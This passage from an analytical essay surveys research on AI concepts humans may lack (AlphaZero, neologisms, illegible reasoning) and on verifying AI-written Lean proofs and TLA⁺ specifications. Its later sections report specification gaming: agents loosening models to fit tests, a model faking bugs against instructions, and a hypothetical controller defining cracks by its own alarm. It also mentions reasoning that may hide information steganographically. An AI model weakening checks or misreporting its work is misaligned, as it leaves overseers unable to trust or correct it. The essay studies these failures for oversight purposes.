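A few concepts became harder to recover later in training. The match with Stockfish's score for threats rose and then fell, and after about 100,000 steps the later layers revealed less about Stockfish's score for material, the total value of a player's pieces. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would predict this pattern, but AlphaZero may simply have developed a better version of the same idea, since Stockfish's score is only one formula for threats. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers may be choosing moves or computing features outside the set of concepts they tested. An automated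 search for patterns in those layers found many that nobody could explain.

Different training runs of AlphaZero also came to favour different moves, even though the systems had the same design and learned the same game. In one common opening, two of four runs gave about 90 per cent probability to a knight move, while the other two gave 86 and 89 per cent to a pawn move. Human experts consider the moves about equally good. The systems might still have shared the underlying concepts.

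### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people didn't have. They looked for directions in the network's activity that scored higher along AlphaZero's chosen sequence of moves than along inferior ones. They kept a candidate only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which mostly failed to find the relevant moves, could learn to find them from examples. The candidate also had to be expressed better by AlphaZero's games than by human games.

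Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

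The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group that practiced on unrelated puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some machine concepts from examples alone, without a teacher who already understands them.

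The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The teachability test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so about 17 of every thousand remained. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas, or patterns that fit only one position. Others may have been important concepts that are hard to teach.

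One surviving concept is new but made of familiar parts. AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. Because the king is now exposed, AlphaZero can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual piece values. Chess players have words for every step, but Schut and colleagues warn that their description may miss part of the concept, which would be a fidelity gap even though the vocabulary seems adequate.

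They also estimated how much AlphaZero's games add to human ones. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns of activity, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. If the number of patterns is a fair proxy for the number of concepts, as they informally suggest, AlphaZero's games involve only about 5 per cent more concepts. This is a single measurement of a finished system, so it can't show whether the difference grew as AlphaZero improved.

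### Deeper layers are not stronger players

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion, that AI systems become "increasingly alien" as they optimise for performance. They probed a chess network with 270 million parameters and 18 layers for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. Their probes detected the concepts with about 80 to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 (guessing would give 50 per cent).

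This doesn't show that concepts drift as systems improve, because the layers all belong to the same network, and every position passes through the early layers before the later ones. The later layers may keep only what they need to choose a move, after the network has already used the human concepts. To test whether concepts drift as ability increases, researchers would have to probe a series of increasingly strong networks, as McGrath and colleagues did.

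They also trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Accuracy fell for all six concepts. For knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to dislodge, one method's accuracy fell from 84 to 72 per cent. This result matters more for specifications, because an engineer who used a probe to connect a network's activity to the word "cracked" could face the same problem when the plant's operating conditions changed.

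### A word that means something else to a machine

Researchers can also give a language model a new word and ask what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added words to Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. They adjusted only the numbers that represent each new word, until requests using the word produced the behaviour in their examples.

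They trained one such word to produce single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models thus treated "lack" as a request for brevity, which few people would guess.

However, brevity is an ordinary human concept, and only the word for it, "lack", is strange. An approver who read "lack" in a specification written by such a model would face a fidelity gap but not an expressive gap.

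Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also tested how well English could replace seven trained words. They measured how far each version moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples.

| Request | Average share of the change reproduced |
|---|---|
| Trained word | 92% |
| Long English description | 83% |
| Best single-word synonym | 39% |

Long descriptions did almost as well as the trained words on average, which supports the view that many missing words can be replaced by longer descriptions in existing language. However, for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the description reproduced only 32 per cent of the change. For a word that meant "give a wrong answer", the description scored 127 per cent, partly because it included instructions to refuse or to output random characters. Those answers are wrong in a different way from the ones the trained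 word produced, so a high score doesn't prove that a description is faithful.

People chose these seven concepts, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that only machines have. A further test came closer to such a concept by training a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Given Gemini's code, a language with a term for running programs could define that concept in a line, but a person couldn't reliably recognise such answers by reading them. The trained word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for five examples in the prompt.

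Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method with the model Mistral 7B. When they asked the model about a trained word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes produced made-up words such as "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to produce the trained word. They describe the gap between human and machine concepts as "possibly growing" but didn't measure it.

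### Reasoning that people can't read

Strange language also appears without anyone adding words to a model. Developers often train reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, by rewarding correct final answers. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that three of these models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then give a coherent answer. Across 14 models, the reasoning of larger models tended to be less legible than that of smaller ones trained the same way. Harder questions also made the reasoning less legible.

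Among the studies of language models, this trend fits the growth claim best. But illegible text need not contain new concepts, and there are several other explanations:

- **A more efficient language.** The odd words might pack more meaning into less space. Translating them into plain English should then make the reasoning longer or less accurate.
- **Useless by-products.** Training rewards a whole successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing to it. Deleting those words should then make no difference.
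- **Drift.** A model might use an odd word for an ordinary idea, much as Gemma used "lack", because nothing in training discourages it. Replacing the word with its ordinary equivalent should then restore legibility at no cost.

The paper also considers steganography, in which a model hides information in text that looks innocent or meaningless. When the researchers cut off the reasoning at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the illegible part helped the model answer correctly. However, cutting reasoning short can reduce accuracy even when all of it is legible. A better test would compare this drop with the drop from removing the same amount of legible reasoning.

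Only the first explanation might involve new concepts, and even an efficient language could be mostly abbreviations. Claude models were notably more legible than the other three, so the problem may depend on a model's training as well as its size.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether AI systems' concepts move away from ours as they improve, a study has to compare systems of different ability and be able to detect concepts that people lack. Each existing study does only one of these.

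| Study | Compares rising ability? | Can detect concepts people lack? |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Roughly | No |
| McGrath and colleagues | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Schut and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Lomasov and colleagues | No | Only indirectly |

A more direct experiment would measure what share of the features that affect a model's behaviour people can define within a fixed length. It could work like this:

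1. Choose a series of models that developers trained in the same way, with abilities from below human level to well above it.
2. Use an automated method to divide each network's activity into features. Keep those that change the model's behaviour when researchers switch them off.
3. Ask people to define each feature in at most 50 words, using a vocabulary settled beforehand.
4. Give each definition to other people and ask them to predict whether the feature is active in new cases. Half the cases should be active, because someone could otherwise do well on a rare feature by always answering "no".
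5. Count a feature as defined if the predictions are at least 90 per cent correct, and compare the undefined share across the models.

Researchers should then repeat the experiment with a limit of 500 words. These invented results show why the longer limit matters.

| Undefined share | Below human level | At human level | Above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A, 50 words | 30% | 40% | 60% |
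| Outcome A, 500 words | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Outcome B, 50 words | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Outcome B, 500 words | 20% | 35% | 55% |

In outcome A, stronger models have more complicated features, but people can still define as many of them as they could for weaker models if they write longer definitions. A specification would become longer without becoming less complete. In outcome B, longer definitions hardly help, which would be much better evidence for the growth claim. Testing only with the 50-word limit would not distinguish the two outcomes.

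The experiment would need about 330 features per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 35 per cent. People would also have to spend the same time on each feature, because failing to find a short definition doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers could estimate how many definitions pass by luck by shuffling them among the features, much as Gröger and colleagues shuffled captions.

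The number of features depends on how finely a method divides them, so researchers should also weight each feature by how much the model's behaviour changes without it. To address safety, they could repeat the calculation using only features that affect outcomes people already consider harmful, though this would miss harms nobody has recognised.

Chess would be a convenient place to start, because the Leela Chess Zero project, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, has published networks from many stages of training. Researchers would also need to test language models before and after reward training, since a trend found in systems trained by self-play might not appear in systems that learned from human text.

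## Who can check the definitions when AI writes them

AI systems already write definitions faster than people can read them. Mathematics in 2026 shows how a fixed language can accommodate new definitions. Lean's logical rules don't change when somebody adds a term, and teams of AI agents have added millions of lines of definitions and proofs.

### What Lean can and can't check

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

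*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The author would eventually discover the mistake, because Lean would reject every attempted proof.

Lean does not warn the author when a statement is too weak. Suppose an author formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem excludes zero but adds the condition that *a* = *b*. The statement is then true and has a short proof, because 2*a*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ would make 2 the *n*th power of a fraction, which is impossible. Lean would accept the proof even if the author had named the statement "Fermat's Last Theorem".

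Familiar symbols can also have unfamiliar meanings. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, and Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) point out in *ProofVMM* that the square root of a negative number in Lean is 0. Lean also sets any number divided by zero to 0. If a broken thermometer in the cooling plant read 0 kelvin, the ratio *R = P / T* would therefore be 0, and the plant would satisfy "*R* stays below 0.25" at any pressure.

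### How much people have to read

In October 2026 the company Axiom released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem puts each of these groups in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by its staff produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

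A reader who wants to know what the agents proved can skip almost all of those lines. Buzzard reports that the file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The reading times below assume 100 lines an hour and 2,000 working hours a year.

| What a person reads | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 43.1 million | 215 years |
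| Everything the statement imports | 250,000 | 15 months |
| The crucial definitions | 5,600 | 56 hours |

The crucial definitions make up 0.013 per cent of the project's lines. People therefore have little to check for this theorem, because a computer checks the proof and a specialist could read the definitions in under two weeks. But as of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

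The ratio may make a fixed language look better than it is, because mathematicians had spent decades finding compact descriptions of these groups. At 50 lines a page, the 5,600 lines would fill 112 pages. The cooling plant's "disturbed" would fill 33,000 pages, and it may have no compact description.

Statements can also be long because a library is incomplete. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library. Human experts have checked Mathlib's definitions, but Mathlib still lacks some that the conjecture needs. Once people check and add the missing definitions, later statements can use them without anyone rereading them.

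Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's agents stated the classification correctly is that they proved it. If they had mistakenly defined some other group as the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would have rejected any proof. However, a proof that every finite simple group is on the list would not expose a definition loose enough to let in extra groups.

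Errors of this second kind are more likely in safety requirements. A developer who tries several versions of a requirement until one can be proved will tend to end up with a weak version, because weak requirements are easier to prove. A proof is therefore weaker evidence that a definition is right when the same developer could change the definition while searching for the proof.

### Code that proves something else

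In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem, and he suspects that some of it was unfinished.

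Lean can express the statements missing from these cases, and a mathematician who knows Lean can usually see that they are missing, so the cases show neither an expressive gap nor a cost gap. But the omissions are found only if someone checks. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten connected projects that aimed to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. A website marked five as "Proved", but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered fixed numerical cases or finite tables.

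AI systems can do some of this comparison. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a Lean statement matches the one in a paper. The model can misjudge the match, but it can't make an unproved statement count as proved, because ordinary software checks whether statements are proved. Mickus and Petkevičius report that in 17.9 per cent of the cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that the code covered a result, the Lean statement was weaker than the paper's. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake in the tests, but it recognised only 52.4 per cent of the results that the code did cover. A judge this cautious could roughly halve the number of correct statements that people have to read, but they would still have to read every statement the judge didn't accept.

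A paper's author can also check the translation. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching phrase in the paper, and marks any assumption that the paper doesn't state. In one example, the author could use this list to check the assumptions without reading the proofs in about 26,000 lines of code. This works well because the author knows what the paper was supposed to mean.

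### The Yang–Mills review

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, received a more thorough review. The theorem is that a quantum version of the theory exists as a mathematical object. A computer could check the proof, but five physicists and mathematicians had to decide whether the object was Yang–Mills theory.

There are several ways to define a quantum field theory mathematically. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used Lean to prove that a much simpler theory, in which particles don't interact, satisfies one standard list of axioms. So proving that a theory satisfies those axioms doesn't show that it is Yang–Mills theory. The team also chose some unconventional constructions because these fitted Lean's existing library better. Such choices can be harmless, but a reviewer has to know the physics to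 judge whether they are.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that in early November the committee was checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. By 25 November the committee had finished with OpenAI's first submission. Douglas and colleagues describe the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim as "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

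The mistake was therefore in the test, not the mathematics. Lean's language could express both the first test and the stronger ones, but Lean could not detect that the first was too weak. The experts could, because they already knew what a Yang–Mills theory had to be like. On the same day, they released the rest of the material they had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed.

### Software models that fit too well

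A description of software, unlike one in pure mathematics, can be compared with a running program. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write specifications of 48 real systems in TLA⁺, a language based on Lamport's TLA. Each specification included a model of what the program does and a list of invariants, conditions that should hold in every state the program can reach.

Without special guidance, the agents often invented paths through the code, oversimplified how parallel processes interact or copied models they had seen in training. Giving the plain agent the standard tools for checking TLA⁺ raised its score only from 81 to 82 per cent on a test of model quality in five of the systems. Specula scored 100 per cent by giving the agent more feedback from the running program. The agents already knew TLA⁺ but needed more information about the system they were describing.

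Specula first records real runs of the program and checks that the model allows them. An agent can cheat on this check by making the model too permissive. In one case, several servers kept copies of the same log, and the agent let a server overwrite the end of its log with whatever arrived. The recorded runs then fitted the model, but a delayed message could erase an entry the server had already committed. Specula therefore also searches the model's possible states for any that break an invariant. This search exposed the error, and the correct model overwrites entries only when they conflict.

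Specula's agents had to repair their models for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36. They fixed 91 per cent of the errors in models and invariants with one revision each, though one invariant took four. The finished specifications helped find 249 bugs, 207 of them new. This is good evidence that AI systems can write useful specifications when those specifications can be checked against the real world and corrected.

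But running a program shows only what it does, not what it should do. For example, a common rule for databases is that a committed entry must be in permanent storage. MongoDB, a widely used database, can instead report an entry as committed while it is still only in memory, which is faster. Specula found in the program's history that the developers had chosen this, and wrote a weaker invariant to match. A hospital that needs its records to survive a power cut might want the stronger rule.

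About 87 per cent of Specula's invariants cite the program's own code or comments as evidence. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the invariants may not capture every property a system should have. A requirement that no developer had thought of would probably be missing from them.

### How well people read specifications

People may not notice what is missing either. *The Illusion of Understanding* (Foy, 2023) describes an experiment by Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Participants read the rules for a robot playing capture the flag, presented as logical formulas, in words close to ordinary English or as decision trees, and judged whether a robot following them would always win. They were right only about 45 per cent of the time, whichever form they saw. People trained in formal specification did only slightly better than novices but were much more confident.

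The most worrying result for an approver is that participants tended to trust the rules and miss ways the robot could lose, even though the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph. But participants had to work out the consequences of the rules themselves, which software can often do. The Yang–Mills committee had a different task, comparing definitions with a theory its members knew well. The experiment is a reason not to give people a formula and count their approval as a check, but it doesn't show that experts with time and suitable tools can't check definitions.

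### Did the fixed language cope?

Lean worked well as a language. People and AI agents used it to express the classification of finite simple groups and the existence of a quantum field theory, and its checker exposed errors that human readers had missed. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record of the classification. Defenders of a fixed language predicted this success, arguing that a rich enough language can define any later concept.

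Others think the hard part has only moved. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematicians come to accept a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that a flood of AI proofs will exhaust the human attention this requires. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, whose group audits AI-written proofs, says there are too few experts to check many of them.

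Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program stops. The difficulty comes from ambiguous prose, and the theorem applies to a method that must resolve every ambiguity. A person can still ask an author which meaning was intended. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't follow its written proof. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little remaining doubt that the result is correct. If the Lean statement is right, a mismatch between the two proofs doesn't make the theorem false, though it matters to someone who wants to learn from the written one.

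Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different gaps. The Lean record is evidence against a growing expressive gap, at least in mathematics, and it shows that a computer can do most of the checking. But people still have to decide whether the statements and definitions capture the intended meaning, and AI systems can produce them much faster than people can review them.

Avigad and colleagues want libraries that people can build on. They recall a project on packing spheres in eight dimensions whose members found it easier to throw away AI-written code than to clean it up. Such libraries would also make definitions easier to trust, because someone is more likely to notice something odd about a definition if hundreds of people use it in their own proofs than if it serves only one theorem.

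### When no expert already has the concept

In all the mathematical cases, somebody already knew what the definitions had to capture. If only an AI system has a concept, a committee has no standard definition to check the AI's definition against.

Often nobody needs to check the definitions an AI writes. Suppose an AI system proves that the cooling plant's pressure never exceeds 80 bar, using a concept it calls "phase 7" that no engineer understands. As long as the theorem and its assumptions use only familiar terms, engineers can trust the proof without knowing what phase 7 is. Mickus and Petkevičius similarly argue that a bizarre lemma inside a finished proof can't make the conclusion false, so reviewers need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The 43.1 million lines behind the classification could contain many strange concepts without making the theorem any less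 certain.

Phase 7 becomes a problem if it appears in the theorem's assumptions. "The pressure stays below 80 bar while the plant is in phase 7" is useful only to operators who can tell when the plant is in phase 7. An approver could therefore demand that statements and assumptions use only terms that people have already checked. This would block some good upgrades, but new concepts inside the system would not by themselves add to what people have to review.

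That rule doesn't help when people need the new term to state the harm, as with "cracked". Engineers can then test the term by cutting open a random sample of pipes. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the pipes that don't set off an alarm are cracked, they would have to cut open about 3,000 of those pipes and find no cracks. They wouldn't have to understand how the alarm works.

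### When the system defines the terms of its own approval

The problem is worse when the system under review also writes the definition. Suppose the upgraded controller defines a cracked pipe as one that sets off the controller's own alarm. The requirement to lower the pressure within a minute of a crack appearing now means lowering it within a minute of the alarm, so it no longer covers cracks that the alarm misses. The controller can prove that it meets this new requirement, and Lean will accept the proof. The definition also passes the logicians' tests, because it is only shorthand and makes nothing new provable about pressure.

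The controller may not intend to deceive anyone, since its alarm may be its only concept of a crack. But training can also reward weak definitions directly. Amster and colleagues describe AlphaVerus, a system whose designers had to account for the fact that a model rewarded for verified code will learn to weaken the specification. AlphaVerus therefore tests each specification by trying to satisfy it with a trivial program. In Specula's tests, a weaker model had to reproduce 39 supposed bugs and faked six by forcing the program into illegal states, which its instructions forbade.

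A search for trivial programs would expose the controller's circular definition. If the alarm were disconnected, no pipe would count as cracked, so a controller that did nothing about cracks would pass. Defining cracks by a fixed copy of today's alarm program would prevent this, because a controller that ignored that program's warnings would fail. The definition would still miss cracks that don't trigger the alarm.

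Translating the specification back into English might catch this second version. In the method Amster and colleagues propose, the translating model isn't given the original requirement, so it can't just copy that requirement. The translation might be that the pressure must fall within a minute of a certain program returning 1. An approver who had asked for protection against cracks would then know to ask how that program's output relates to cracks.

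A second AI system could try to answer, but if it had learned from the same recordings, it might miss the same cracks. If it had learned from people's approval, it might give the answer people expected, as in the example of the diamond and the photograph. Evidence from the pipes doesn't have this problem if engineers choose which pipes to cut and withhold some of the results from the controller. Otherwise, the controller could fit its definition to the known cases, as Specula's agents fitted their models to recorded runs.

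Engineers could also use the hidden results to test later alarms, as long as they had kept the sound recordings and those alarms didn't need another sensor. They would need new pipes once developers had used the old results to choose between several alarms, because the chosen alarm might have done well partly by luck.
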